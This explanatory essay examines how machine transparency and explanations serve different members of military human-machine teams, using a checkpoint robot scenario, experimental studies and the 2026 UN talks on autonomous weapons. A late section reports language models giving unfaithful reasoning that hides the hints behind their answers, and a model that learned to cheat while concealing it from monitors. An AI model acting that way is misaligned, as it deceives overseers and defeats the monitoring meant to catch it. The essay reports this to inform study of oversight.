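People on the same team need to know different things about a machine, and some have much less time than others to find out. An engineer can study a robot's mistakes for months, but a soldier may have seconds to judge whether its warning is right, so an explanation that suits the engineer may be useless to the soldier.

*Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming* (Verhagen, 2026) distinguishes transparency from explainability, which people often confuse. A machine is transparent when it discloses information and explainable when it clarifies that information. A screen that displays "60 km/h" discloses a speed, but it explains that speed to a newcomer only if it adds that drivers normally slow to 20 km/h before a checkpoint.

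Suppose a surveillance robot watches the road to a field hospital. It is unarmed, but it alerts soldiers at a checkpoint to vehicles that may be car bombs. It flags a white pickup that is 400 metres from the checkpoint, low at the rear and approaching at 60 km/h. The pickup is bringing a wounded farmer and six of his relatives to the hospital. A car bomb could kill people at the checkpoint from 100 metres away, so the soldiers have 18 seconds before the pickup gets that close.

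### What people need to know about a machine

In 2014 Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory sorted the information a machine should disclose into three levels. The first covers the machine's actions and goals, the second its reasons for them, and the third its predictions and how certain they are. The levels follow Mica Endsley's account of situation awareness, in which a person perceives what is around them, understands it and anticipates what comes next. At the checkpoint, the robot has marked the pickup as a possible bomb (level one) because the pickup is low and fast (level two). It predicts that the pickup will be dangerously close in 18 seconds, but can't see what the pickup is carrying (level three).

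Matthew Johnson and colleagues argued that because teammates depend on one another, they need observability (each can see the relevant parts of what the other is doing and knows), predictability (each can rely on what the other will do when planning their own actions) and directability (each can influence what the other does). A machine can provide much of this without giving reasons. Brake lights let the driver behind see that a car is slowing, and an indicator lets them predict that it will turn. The Uber test car was directable, since its operator could take the wheel at any time, but she couldn't see that the system had failed to identify the object near the car's lane.

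Tim Miller, a computer scientist (not the Miller who wrote about responsibility for weapons), reviewed research on how people explain things to each other. He found that people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened rather than something else. A soldier who asks why the robot marked the pickup may mean "why a bomb rather than a farm truck?" The low rear end is a poor answer to that question, because farm trucks are often low at the rear too. He may instead mean "why this pickup and not the one before it?", and the answer could be that this one drove past the stop sign. Miller also found that people want one or two causes rather than a complete list, so a designer has to guess which contrast the soldier will have in mind.

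### The same pickup, explained to each person

| Person | Question | Time to get an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Tester | When does the robot get it wrong, and what is it reacting to? | Weeks or months before use |
| Commander | Should we use it here, and within what limits? | Hours, sometimes minutes |
| Operator | Is it right about this vehicle, and what do I have to do? | 18 seconds |
| Teammate | What will it do next, and what should I do differently? | A few seconds |
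| Investigator | Why did it mark this vehicle, and who knew what? | Months, but only with data saved at the time |
| Victims | Why did you do this to us, and who will answer for it? | Soon, and again whenever new facts emerge |

**The tester** needs to know what the robot reacts to as well as how often it errs, because a robot can be right for the wrong reason. If every car bomb in its training pictures was a white pickup, it may have learned to look for white pickups. A useful test report would read:

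> We tested the robot on 2,400 vehicles, 60 of them with dummy bombs. It marked 54 of those 60 and 117 of the 2,340 harmless vehicles (5%). It reacts mainly to a low rear end and high speed. Colour makes almost no difference. No test vehicle was carrying wounded people.

The last sentence matters most here, and it is the easiest to leave out because the testers have to think of something that never came up.

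**The commander** has no use for a list of every reason the robot might have for marking a vehicle. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, points out that such a list would either be too long to help or leave out things the machine will encounter. The commander needs someone to apply the test results to this particular road:

> About 400 harmless vehicles use this road each day, so the robot will probably raise about 20 false alarms a day. Nobody has tested it near a hospital, where innocent drivers may be overloaded and in a hurry. Its marks can help in deciding whom to warn, but a mark alone is not enough to justify firing.

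If a car bomb comes once a month, the soldiers will get about 600 false alarms for each bomb. A commander who knows this has good reason to accept the last sentence.

**The operator** has to read the message and look at the road within the same 18 seconds:

> POSSIBLE CAR BOMB. White pickup, 400 m, 18 seconds. Low at rear, speeding. Cargo not seen. Robot is flashing stop signal. You decide on warning shots and fire.

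This takes about seven seconds to read at four words a second, so the operator should know the layout well enough from training to go straight to the part he needs. A score such as "81%" would be quicker to read, but he couldn't check it, whereas he can check through binoculars that the pickup is low at the rear.

If he were working from a bunker 50 kilometres away, the screen might also be his only view of the road. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022) treats the interface as a critical part of human control because operators use it to monitor a system and, if necessary, override it. Operators may get even less time in future. In its revised targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026, the Pentagon envisages AI that starts actions while people monitor it, and expects AI to speed up operations, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting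 Military Targets*.

**The teammate** is a medic standing by the road near the robot, which is about to cross for a better view of the pickup's cargo. She isn't looking at a screen, so she gets a message in her headset:

> Fast vehicle from the north. Robot crossing to the left. Stay right, behind the wall.

She needs to know where the robot is going before it moves, not why it suspects the pickup. Verhagen designed a firefighting robot that works on a similar principle. It drives itself but proposes and explains each intermediate destination, which matters in smoke, where steering by camera is difficult.

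**The investigator** comes later. Suppose the operator fires 14 seconds after the warning and kills the driver. The investigator has months to work, but the robot must have saved the data at the time. If the army has since updated the software, running it again may explain a different machine's decision. The record might read:

> At 14:02:07, software version 3.2 marked the vehicle as a possible car bomb, with a score of 0.81 against a threshold of 0.75. If the vehicle's rear had been at normal height, the score would have been 0.42 and the software would not have marked it. The screen displayed "cargo not seen". The operator fired at 14:02:21.

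The investigator can use the record to answer the kind of question Miller described, because it shows what would have had to be different for the robot to let the pickup pass. But it doesn't show whether the commander had read the warning about hospitals, or whether anyone had passed it on to the operator. They will need orders and interviews for that.

**The victims** need an account of what people did, and a person should give it to them:

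> Our soldiers killed your brother. He had done nothing wrong. A machine marked his pickup as a possible bomb because it was low at the back and moving fast, and a soldier fired without knowing who was inside. We were using the machine near a hospital without having tested it there. We are investigating the officer who approved that, and I will come back and tell you what we find.

The explanation of the machine's output takes up half a sentence of this account. The family will probably care more about why the army trusted the machine. The families in Minab were still waiting for such an account in mid-October, more than seven months after the strike.

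### The American rule on interfaces

The Department of Defense's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires the interface to "be readily understandable to trained operators" so that they can make informed decisions about attacking targets. The directive gives the example of an interface that makes clear which steps the operator must take and which the system will carry out itself. The interface must also provide "transparent feedback on system status" and clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

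The clause does not specify how quickly an operator must understand the interface, how much training counts as enough, or how to test that understanding. Its example concerns only the division of work, so the last two sentences of the operator's message at the checkpoint might satisfy the clause. Feedback on status belongs to Chen's first level. The clause doesn't mention the machine's reasons or its level of confidence.

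Another clause comes closer to requiring reasons. It calls for technologies and data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". Under this wording, the personnel do the explaining, and an engineer in an office who can explain the robot may count as relevant personnel even if the soldier at the checkpoint does not know why it marked the pickup.

The directive leaves so much open because it covers everything from ships' guns to drones, and no single time limit would suit them all. But the Pentagon could require each weapon programme to set its own limit and test it. For the checkpoint robot, testers could show trained soldiers 50 recorded alarms, give them five seconds for each, and ask what the robot will do next and what they must do themselves.

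### What the machine needs to know about its people

The medic may have information the robot lacks. Suppose the hospital has just told her by radio that a wounded farmer is on his way in a white pickup. If she can only listen to her headset, the operator may fire before she can warn him. She needs a quick way to send that information to both the robot and the operator. Chen's group later extended its model to include information flowing from people to the machine.

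People also need to tell a machine what they want to achieve. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) draws on mission command, the military practice of telling subordinates what to achieve and letting them decide how. Mission command depends on the commander's intent, which Australian doctrine defines as a "clear and concise expression of the operation's purpose, method and end state". At the checkpoint, the purpose is to keep the hospital safe and open to the wounded. A robot told only to keep the hospital safe will treat every speeding, overloaded vehicle as a danger, even though some are carrying wounded people to the hospital.

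Intent is hard to turn into software because a human subordinate fills in much of what an order leaves out. Designers can still give the robot a simple version of intent. For example, whenever the robot marks a vehicle, it could ask the hospital whether patients are expected and display the answer.

The machine must also be able to detect whether the people on its team are fit to act. Hepworth and colleagues point out that in war a team leader may die, a subordinate may lose contact with the team, and stress and exhaustion change how people behave. Uber's designers assumed the operator would be attentive, while Auto GCAS avoids having to check the pilot's fitness by acting only at the last moment. The checkpoint robot could require the operator to press a button within three seconds of an alarm and alert a second soldier if he doesn't.

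This check can fail too, because a healthy operator may be too busy aiming to press a button. The designers should therefore consider what happens if the robot wrongly concludes that nobody is there. The mistake does little harm if the robot only sounds a louder alarm, but an armed robot that took a missing reply as permission to fire could kill someone.

### Do soldiers need reasons or familiarity?

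The ICRC's demand that users be able to explain what their weapons do seems natural, because the law of war judges attackers partly by what they had grounds to believe. A soldier who shells a house on a hunch and happens to hit a headquarters has still failed to verify the target. If the operator at the checkpoint can say only that the robot is usually right, he knows very little about this pickup. Accountability also requires an explanation, because without one an investigator may be unable to tell whether the fault lay in the training data, the threshold or the soldier's judgment.

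Wood accepts that explanations help engineers train a system and find out why it failed. But he thinks soldiers mainly need to predict when a system will go wrong. Many autonomous weapons contain no AI, and it is clear why an anti-radar missile attacked a radar. For systems whose inner workings nobody can follow, he recommends the kind of familiarity a handler has with a dog.

Handlers often know when a dog is about to misbehave, even though they can't read its mind. Wood can tell apart six kinds of sniffing in his Labrador, Buddy, including the kind that means Buddy has smelled food and hopes to eat it before Wood can intervene. He could describe this to a stranger as faster and more frantic sniffing, but the stranger wouldn't know how Buddy normally sniffs. Wood thinks he can probably predict Buddy's behaviour better than an animal psychologist could, even though the psychologist knows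 much more about why dogs behave as they do.

In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood (2026) develops the comparison into a proposal for armed forces. Future handlers would join a system while it was still in training, learn what data it was using and try to trick or break it. In the field they would decide whether it was safe to use, call off a strike if it wasn't, and bear responsibility for the outcome. Afterwards they would help with repairs and have a say in any retraining. Verhagen's simulations give this some support by suggesting that people judge more accurately how far to trust a machine when they act jointly with it.

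Wood also thinks explanations can do harm in combat. He cites an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in which software mapped the parts of a dog photograph that counted as evidence for a Siberian husky. The map looked convincing, but the software's map of the evidence for a transverse flute was almost identical. Explanations detailed enough to reveal such problems may take too long to read. Armies might also assume that anyone who can read the explanations can operate the system, and so provide too little training. Puscas similarly warns that displays meant to show how an AI works add complexity that can itself compromise human control.

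Specifying who the explanation is for resolves part of the disagreement. Wood wants engineers to have reasons before and after a mission, and his handlers would also learn why the system had failed. Those who stress accountability can get much of what they want from a good record, even if the operator doesn't read it during the action. The two sides still disagree about whether the operator needs a reason in those 18 seconds.

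The law sometimes lets people act on a reliable signal that nobody can explain. In 2013 the US Supreme Court accepted that a trained dog's alert can justify searching a car for drugs if the dog has performed reliably in training or certification. The ruling supports Wood, but a soldier who fires on the wrong car can't undo the mistake, while police who search the wrong car can apologise and let the driver go.

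Wood's favourite historical example, the USS Vincennes disaster, is also inconclusive. He attributes it to poor teamwork rather than opaque technology, and the crew did overlook correct data. But showing the airliner's current altitude on the captain's large screens might have helped more than a detailed explanation or a closer relationship with the ship's computers.

The comparison with dogs becomes weaker when an army has many identical machines. A fault in networked software can spread to many weapons, as Wood concedes, while a dog's bad habit stays with that dog. A software update can also suddenly make a handler's experience out of date. Wood's 2024 argument sets aside systems that keep learning during use, but Puscas expects armies to have such systems and operators to need additional training to keep up.

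Familiarity can also make people too attached to a machine. Wood mentions a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot. Wood suggests that handlers might bond with the program rather than the body it controls, so that they would be willing to lose the body.

A handler's instinct also leaves no record. If he refuses to use the robot because something feels wrong, he may be right, but nobody can check his reasoning or pass it on to his replacement. Trusting the handler may be enough if armies act in good faith, as Wood assumes, but investigators also have to deal with armies that don't.

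### A situation never met in training

Familiarity comes from past cases, so it is a poor guide to a case unlike any of them. Wood accepts that new environments will always be difficult for AI, and thinks good handlers will know this. He quotes Arthur Holland Michel, who describes a drone that maps a network of tunnels and says its operators can't know what it will do because they don't know what it will find. Wood replies that nobody knows exactly what a soldier would do in those tunnels either. People need to be able to predict what the drone will do if it meets a particular thing.

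That is a good answer when the new situation is made up of familiar parts. But at the checkpoint, the handler first has to notice that the situation is new. The pickup looks like dozens of others he has seen, and the robot marks it in the usual way. A dog that meets something strange may hesitate or whine, and its handler will notice. Image-recognition software can give a high score to something quite unlike its training examples, and a score of 0.81 looks the same whether or not those examples included anything similar.

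A short reason can help here because a soldier can combine it with knowledge the robot lacks. "Low at rear, speeding" also describes a pickup full of people rushing someone to hospital. A soldier guarding a hospital could think of that, even if the robot's designers never did. Six months of good experience with the robot might instead make him more inclined to believe the mark.

Wood could reply that the explanation comes from the same software and may be just as wrong in a new situation. This objection is serious for explanations like Rudin's maps, but less so for speed and ride height, which the soldier can see for himself. Even so, a list of measurements may still omit whatever really caused the mark. Rudin recommends avoiding opaque models in high-stakes decisions and building ones that people can follow from the start. If a robot scored vehicles only on speed, ride height and whether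 they had passed the stop sign, nothing else could affect the score, but the robot might miss some bombs that a more complex system would catch.

In the pickup's case, the most useful message on the screen might be "unlike any vehicle in training". But software that looks for unfamiliar cases misses some and wrongly flags some familiar ones, so the commander couldn't rely on that message appearing. Even without the message, the rule that a mark alone never justifies firing would protect the family, but it would put the soldiers in more danger if a vehicle did carry a bomb.

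Wood now accepts that explanations could help a handler who already knows the system well, but he warns that they might also give the handler a false sense of security and dull his instincts. He thinks only thorough experiments comparing real teams with and without explanations can show which effect is stronger.

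## Do explanations lead teams to better decisions?

An explanation can improve people's sense that they understand a machine, their predictions of what it will do, or the team's decisions. Researchers don't always distinguish these effects. A soldier at the checkpoint who reads "low at rear, speeding" may feel he understands why the robot marked the pickup, and may correctly predict that it will mark the next overloaded truck. But the message improves his decision only if it helps him tell the farmer's pickup from a car bomb.

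### Understanding a machine and liking its explanations

An early military experiment gave reason for optimism. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (2016), Mercado and colleagues had people direct several unmanned vehicles through a computer, with a software agent recommending a first and a second plan for each mission. Each participant completed three blocks of eight missions, and the agent disclosed a different amount about its plans in each block. In three of every eight missions, the agent's advice was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or intelligence reports.

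People performed better the more the agent disclosed, without reporting more workload or taking longer to respond. They also trusted the agent more, which is a doubtful benefit when it is wrong three times in eight. The result fits what Petrov's case suggested about human checks, because the agent's errors came from things a person could know independently. It is weaker evidence about errors that nobody on the team has the information to spot.

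In a similar study with professionals, *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload* (2024), van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 navigators to interpret information from a system that steers ships clear of collisions and shallow water. Van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, reports that transparency affected situation awareness and task performance but not mental workload. Interpreting such a system correctly is mostly the second outcome, and overruling it while another ship closes in would be a harder test.

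*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) provides the clearest evidence that the outcomes can diverge. The researchers recruited 1,626 online workers, and about 100 completed each version of the experiment. The workers judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school entrance test. The researchers chose the reviews and questions so that the AI was about as accurate as an unaided person. It got 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions right.

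Everyone who had the AI's help saw its recommendation and confidence score. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the review or a short argument written by an expert. On the beer reviews, unaided people were right 82% of the time. With the recommendation and confidence score, they were right 89% of the time, better than either the person or the AI alone. When highlighted words were added, they were right 88% of the time. Adding an explanation of any type did not significantly improve accuracy in any of the three tasks.

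People still liked the explanations. On the beer-review task, 70% of participants found the AI's assistance useful when it included explanations written by experts, which argued for both answers whenever the AI was unsure. Among participants who saw only the AI's confidence, 57% found it useful. The difference was similar on the other two tasks. A manufacturer who asked users only whether the explanations were useful would have concluded that they worked.

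### When an explanation makes people more agreeable

The average combines two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, because they became more willing to accept the recommendation either way. On the book reviews, people who saw an explanation did slightly better when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could easily spot the AI's mistakes there and so learned to rely on it less.

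A calculation shows why such an effect can look like an improvement. The invented reviewer from earlier catches half of a machine's errors and wrongly overrules 4% of its correct answers. Suppose an explanation makes this reviewer more agreeable, so that they catch 40% of the errors and wrongly overrule 2% of the correct answers.

| Machine's error rate | Pair's error rate without the explanation | Pair's error rate with it |
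|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8% | 19.4% |
| 16% | 11.4% | 11.3% |
| 5% | 6.3% | 4.9% |

The explanation has the same effect on the reviewer in every row, yet it seems harmful with a poor machine, useless with a middling one and helpful with a good one. If the last row describes 1,000 proposed strikes, the reviewer lets through 30 strikes on wrong targets with the explanation, compared with 25 without it. Total errors fall only because the reviewer blocks 19 lawful strikes instead of 38. An army that counted all errors equally would adopt the explanation even though more people would be killed by mistake.

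Several older studies reported that explanations improved decisions, but they used machines far more accurate than their users. In one that Bansal and colleagues cite, people working alone identified fake hotel reviews 51% of the time, the AI 87%, and the two together 75%. People would have done better by copying the AI's answers and ignoring its explanations.

Bansal's team tried to prevent blind agreement by showing people the AI's arguments for both answers whenever its confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy hardly changed. Someone can doubt a recommendation and still not know the right answer. These results support Wood's warning about a false sense of security, at least for explanations that give reasons for an answer without making it easy to check.

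### Explanations that are cheap to check

A later series of experiments found that explanations do help people catch errors under some conditions. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) starts from the idea that people weigh the effort of checking a machine against what they gain by it. If reading the explanation takes as much work as doing the task, many will skip it and accept the machine's answer.

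One study asked 731 online participants to find which of four exits led out of a maze. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. For some participants, it also drew its route on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who followed the line could see the mistake.

The drawn route made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong suggestions on small and medium mazes, but they accepted considerably fewer with it on the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares. The estimated difference there was 1.74, apparently in log-odds, with a 95% range of 0.89 to 2.76. If so, someone who would otherwise accept half of the wrong suggestions would accept about 15% of them, with a 95% range of 6% to 29%.

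The same route written out as "left, left, up, right" was no better than no explanation, though it contained the same information. When the researchers coloured the route blue from the point where it broke through a wall, nobody accepted a wrong suggestion. However, only 15 people saw that version, and a real machine that could mark its own mistakes would not need a person to find them. Participants also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when each correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

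Mazes are an unusually favourable case for explanations, because an unbroken line from the entrance to the exit proves that the answer is right, however the AI found it. Few military explanations can prove that. The soldier can confirm through his binoculars that the pickup is low at the rear, but it may still be carrying a farmer. As with mazes, people use an explanation when checking it takes much less effort than working out the answer themselves. They also need to be able to see something that would show that the machine is wrong.

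Forcing people to think is a more demanding remedy. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that used measures such as making people wait before they saw the AI's explanation. People accepted fewer wrong recommendations, but also fewer correct ones. They performed best in the versions they liked and trusted least, which is another reason not to judge an explanation by its popularity. At the checkpoint, the soldier doesn't have time for such a wait.

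### Do people and AI do better together?

The results of single experiments depend heavily on the task, so researchers have pooled them. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. *AutoAnalysis*, which the same three researchers released in October 2026, covers 420 papers on generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. Both analyses express differences in performance in standard deviations, so a value of −0.35 means that the average human-AI pair performed about a third of a standard deviation worse than whatever the researchers compared it with.

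| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Pair compared with the person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Pair compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| Effect of explanations | None that was significant | Larger gains over the person alone |

On average, people did better with AI than without it, but the stronger of the two did better still on its own. The 2024 analysis found that the pair beat both people and AI working alone, by 0.46, when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54, when the AI was better.

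In one set of experiments, an AI was right 73% of the time both at identifying birds and at spotting fake hotel reviews. People identified 81% of the birds correctly on their own and 90% with the AI. On the hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time on their own and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. If so, an explanation can't replace the reviewer's own skill, and human checks become weaker as machines get better at the task than the people checking them.

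The 2026 result linking explanations to better performance is new, but it doesn't contradict Bansal's experiments. The gains are relative to a person working alone, and an explanation can produce them merely by persuading people to follow a better machine. The researchers reported no such link when they compared human-machine pairs with whichever member did better alone. They also examined many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of comparisons, and they call these analyses exploratory. Experiments that used explanations may also have differed in other ways.

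AI agents did nearly all the work on the 2026 analysis. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra read the papers, decided which ones qualified and extracted the numbers. A model from another company rechecked 30 papers at each stage. Its decisions about which papers qualified matched GPT-6 Astra's 83% of the time, and it found no errors in the extracted figures it checked. The human checks were equally small, and the researchers did them themselves. The main finding is still fairly credible, because it matches the 2024 result on an almost entirely different set of studies. But the comparison with AI alone rests on 54 experiments, and removing the outliers shrinks the loss from 0.35 to 0.20.

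Human-AI pairs did better in both comparisons when they divided the work. In most of the 2024 experiments, the AI made a complete recommendation and a person accepted or rejected it, which is also how people approve proposed targets. Software could instead search the images for vehicles while a person finds out from other sources who uses the building. The evidence for dividing the work is also exploratory, but it is consistent with the accidents that involved human checks.

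### Measuring control in rescue teams

In all these experiments, a person judges advice. In Verhagen's simulated rescue tasks, a person and a software agent act together, so what each needs to know depends on what the other is doing. He found that the effects of transparency and explanations change with how closely the two depend on each other. A message that helps someone who must lift rubble together with a robot may only distract someone who is searching another room. So an explanation that helps one kind of team is only weak evidence that it would help another, even if the machine is the same.

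Verhagen also tried to measure meaningful human control, a term people use in demands more often than they define it. He drew on experts' knowledge and focused on tracing, the condition that a system's behavior must be traceable to a person who understands it. Evaluators using his method combine objective indicators with people's own accounts and look for the reasons behind an outcome. For example, they could record whether a firefighter had time to reverse the robot's choice, ask whether she felt responsible for it, and then find out why she let it stand.

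Combining the measures makes sense because each can mislead on its own. A good outcome may be luck. A record that the firefighter could have intervened doesn't show whether she understood what was happening, and she may feel in control when she isn't. But someone still has to decide how much weight to give each measure, and experts who disagree about what control means will probably disagree about the weights too.

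He applied the method to morally sensitive decisions during a fire. People preferred to be more involved than to leave more to the agent, and they took on more moral responsibility when it explained the possible consequences of a decision. Taking responsibility is a fourth outcome, separate from feeling, predicting and deciding. An officer who feels answerable for a strike may take more care over it, but an explanation could also lead her to accept blame unfairly for something she had no real power to change.

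Each simulation paired one person with one agent, and none took place in a real burning building. Verhagen later tested his firefighting robot with people in person and showed recordings to experts and non-experts. He concluded that users of such a system need training and that its software needs further work.

### When the stated reason isn't the real one

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it describes what actually produced the machine's output. An explanation may be unfaithful even if it states something true. For example, the checkpoint robot might display "low at rear" although it marked the pickup mainly for being white. A soldier could then confirm that the rear was low without learning the main reason the robot marked the pickup.

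This can happen because the explanation often comes from a separate process from the one that produced the answer. The highlighted words in Bansal's experiment came from a method called LIME. It hides different words in a review, records how the AI's answer changes, and fits a simple model to those changes. LIME's explanation highlights the words that count most in the simple model. That model only approximates the AI, and may do so badly.

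Saliency maps, like the husky map that Rudin criticised, colour the parts of an image that most affected the output. A bright patch over the pickup's rear shows the soldier where to look, but the robot could have reacted to the low suspension, the number plate or a shadow. Some maps don't even show which parts affected the output. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced what an image-recognition network had learned with random values, and several popular methods still produced much the same maps. Those maps mostly traced the outlines of objects in the picture.

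Language models can give their reasons in words, and many write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning is also generated text, not necessarily a record of how the model reached its conclusion. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. In the remaining cases, the reasoning argued for the answer without mentioning the hint that had prompted it.

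Both models are old, and written reasoning isn't always so unreliable. Researchers at Google DeepMind found in 2025 that models have trouble concealing their aims when a task is too hard to solve without writing down the steps. But training can make the text less informative. When OpenAI penalised a model for writing about cheating in its reasoning, the model learned to cheat without mentioning it. In September 2026 the company said that GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor by reading its reasoning. If its developers find this harder, a soldier who sees a two-line summary should treat it as a claim to check, not as a record of why the model gave its advice.

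Even a claim that passes the check can mislead. Suppose a model proposes a building as a target because an old database lists it as a barracks, but its written reason mentions a high wall and parked trucks. The officer sees both in the latest image and approves. Everything the model wrote is true, but the officer never learns that the proposal depended on a record nobody had verified for years. Ordinary software could show the officer which records the model retrieved and how old they are, without relying on the model's explanation, though this wouldn't prove which record influenced the proposal.

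### What helps in a few seconds

In an emergency, the most promising kind of explanation is a short, concrete observation that a person can check against another source. A soldier with binoculars can check "low at rear", and an officer with a telephone can find out whether a "record last verified in 2016" is still correct. A warning about what the machine can't detect may be even better, because it shows the person where they can contribute. Long written arguments and saliency maps belong before or after the mission, when someone has time to test them.

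A confidence score is quick to read and did well in Bansal's experiment. But everyone who had the AI's help saw one, so we can't tell from the experiment how much the score contributed. The 2024 meta-analysis found no significant benefit from displaying confidence. Bansal's team first had to correct their AI's scores, using examples similar to those in the test. No such examples exist for a robot that has never guarded a hospital, and its score may be least accurate when the soldier most needs it.

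This advice is partly inference, because few of these experiments put people under real time pressure. Bansal's participants spent about 17 seconds on each review, almost exactly as long as the soldier has for the pickup. But they were at home, lost only a few cents for a mistake, and learned after every answer whether they had been right, whereas soldiers may never find out who was in a building they helped to destroy.

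The machines in the experiments were also wrong in 16% to 38% of cases, which constantly reminded people to check them. A more reliable machine would not provide those reminders. By contrast, almost all of the checkpoint robot's alarms are false, so the soldier may stop believing any of them.

Higher stakes could make people check more carefully, as the 50-cent bonus did, but danger often also leaves them less time to check. In combat, an opponent can also study which signs the machine reports and make them look convincing. Rescuers at a fire face no such opponent, so results from simulated rescues should apply better to real rescues than to combat, although smoke may hide what the rescuer needs to check.

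The finding that explanations can make people more willing to accept wrong advice probably also applies in combat, since tired and hurried people have even more reason to accept a plausible argument. Armies could measure the effect when they test reviewers by planting known errors among proposed targets. They could attach the explanation to a random half of the proposals and impose the deadline the reviewers would face in action.

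## What do states now require of human judgment and understandability?

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, so an army would have to choose for itself to test its human checks in this way. The law of war applies to these weapons as it does to any other. In 2026 states agreed for the first time on a detailed text about how people should control them, but the text is not binding, and several clauses about understanding the machine were cut in the last days of the talks.

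### What the UN experts agreed in September

The Group of Governmental Experts adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The core of the report is a set of "elements of an instrument". The group's mandate left open whether the instrument would be a treaty or something weaker.

For most of the talks, the central phrase was "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It appeared in the CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), and the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) reports that in March several states pressed to make it binding throughout a weapon's life. "Context-appropriate" means the right amount of control depends on the situation. A gun that shoots at missiles over open sea may need less human control than a drone that searches a town.

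The draft that states received in July listed what such control involves. In a statement to the group, published as Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Bonnie Docherty picked out four components:

- A responsible chain of command oversees the weapon, so that a person can assess whether its use is lawful.
- People limit the types of target, the area, the duration, and the scale and number of attacks.
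- Only a person can change the targets or the mission parameters.
- People can deactivate or neutralise the weapon.

An officer could satisfy most of this before launching a Harpy by choosing a small area and a short flight. To meet the last point, the officer would also need a working way to stop the Harpy. Nothing on the list requires a person to approve each attack, so the draft was much less restrictive than "human control" might suggest.

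The July draft also required weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The day before adoption, a representative of Nottingham University suggested definitions of these terms, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Under these definitions, a weapon is predictable if people can reliably anticipate its behaviour in foreseeable conditions, and its reliability is the probability that it functions correctly. Traceability means recording and keeping enough data to reconstruct what the weapon did. Explainability means that people can understand its inputs, outputs and behaviour.

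By then, "explainable" had been removed from the draft. Chile and Stop Killer Robots objected, though both noted that the other three terms remained. A day later those were gone too, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), which blames states including Russia and the United States for weakening the text. The final version also no longer refers to ethical considerations or to the design and development of weapons.

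There is a respectable argument for dropping explainability, though it gives no reason to remove reliability or traceability. Wood points out that soldiers mainly need to predict a weapon, and a rule that demanded explanations might produce plausible ones that nobody can check. That argument makes predictability more important. A likelier motive for the removals is that some governments did not want words that could later become new legal duties. According to the United Nations transcript of 4 September, Türkiye accepted the text on the understanding that it creates no such duties and that "must" refers only to obligations each state already has.

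The adopted text does keep a general requirement for understanding. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, presented the report to a preparatory meeting the following week. In the automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he describes a requirement that people can understand how a weapon will be used and what effects to expect in different circumstances. This is close to what a commander needs to know before launch. In his summary, he does not say who must understand these things or how anyone would establish that they do.

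The wording on control changed too. In den Bosch, the American delegate and Türkiye all referred to "control and human judgment", so "human" no longer comes before "control". The Nottingham representative had objected to this change because human control is at stake when a weapon can act alone. The objection is fair as a point about drafting, but the change may matter little in practice. France, which helped negotiate the text, told the preparatory meeting that the text reaffirms human control over these systems.

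A more consequential dispute concerned the words "as feasible", which a late draft added to a paragraph on exercising human judgment. Sri Lanka warned that this would turn a legal duty into a "discretionary operational preference". An army could then call supervision unfeasible in intense fighting, when mistakes are most likely. Defenders of the wording could point out that the law of war already requires only feasible precautions from attackers. But an army partly decides what is feasible when it chooses how fast a weapon acts and how many it launches at once.

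France also noted that the adopted text leaves out legal reviews of modified weapons, limits on a weapon's ability to change its own mission parameters, technical standards for testing, and the practical side of accountability. Each state therefore still has to handle on its own the problem of a weapon that receives new software after passing review.

### What each side wanted from a treaty

In September, 76 states supported negotiations on binding rules, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties. Austria, one of the most determined supporters, told the preparatory meeting that a single set of rules was needed because different national interpretations could undermine international law. It also argued that another round of discussions would not settle the questions left unresolved after three years. Switzerland also wanted a binding instrument, but was willing to combine it with political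 commitments.

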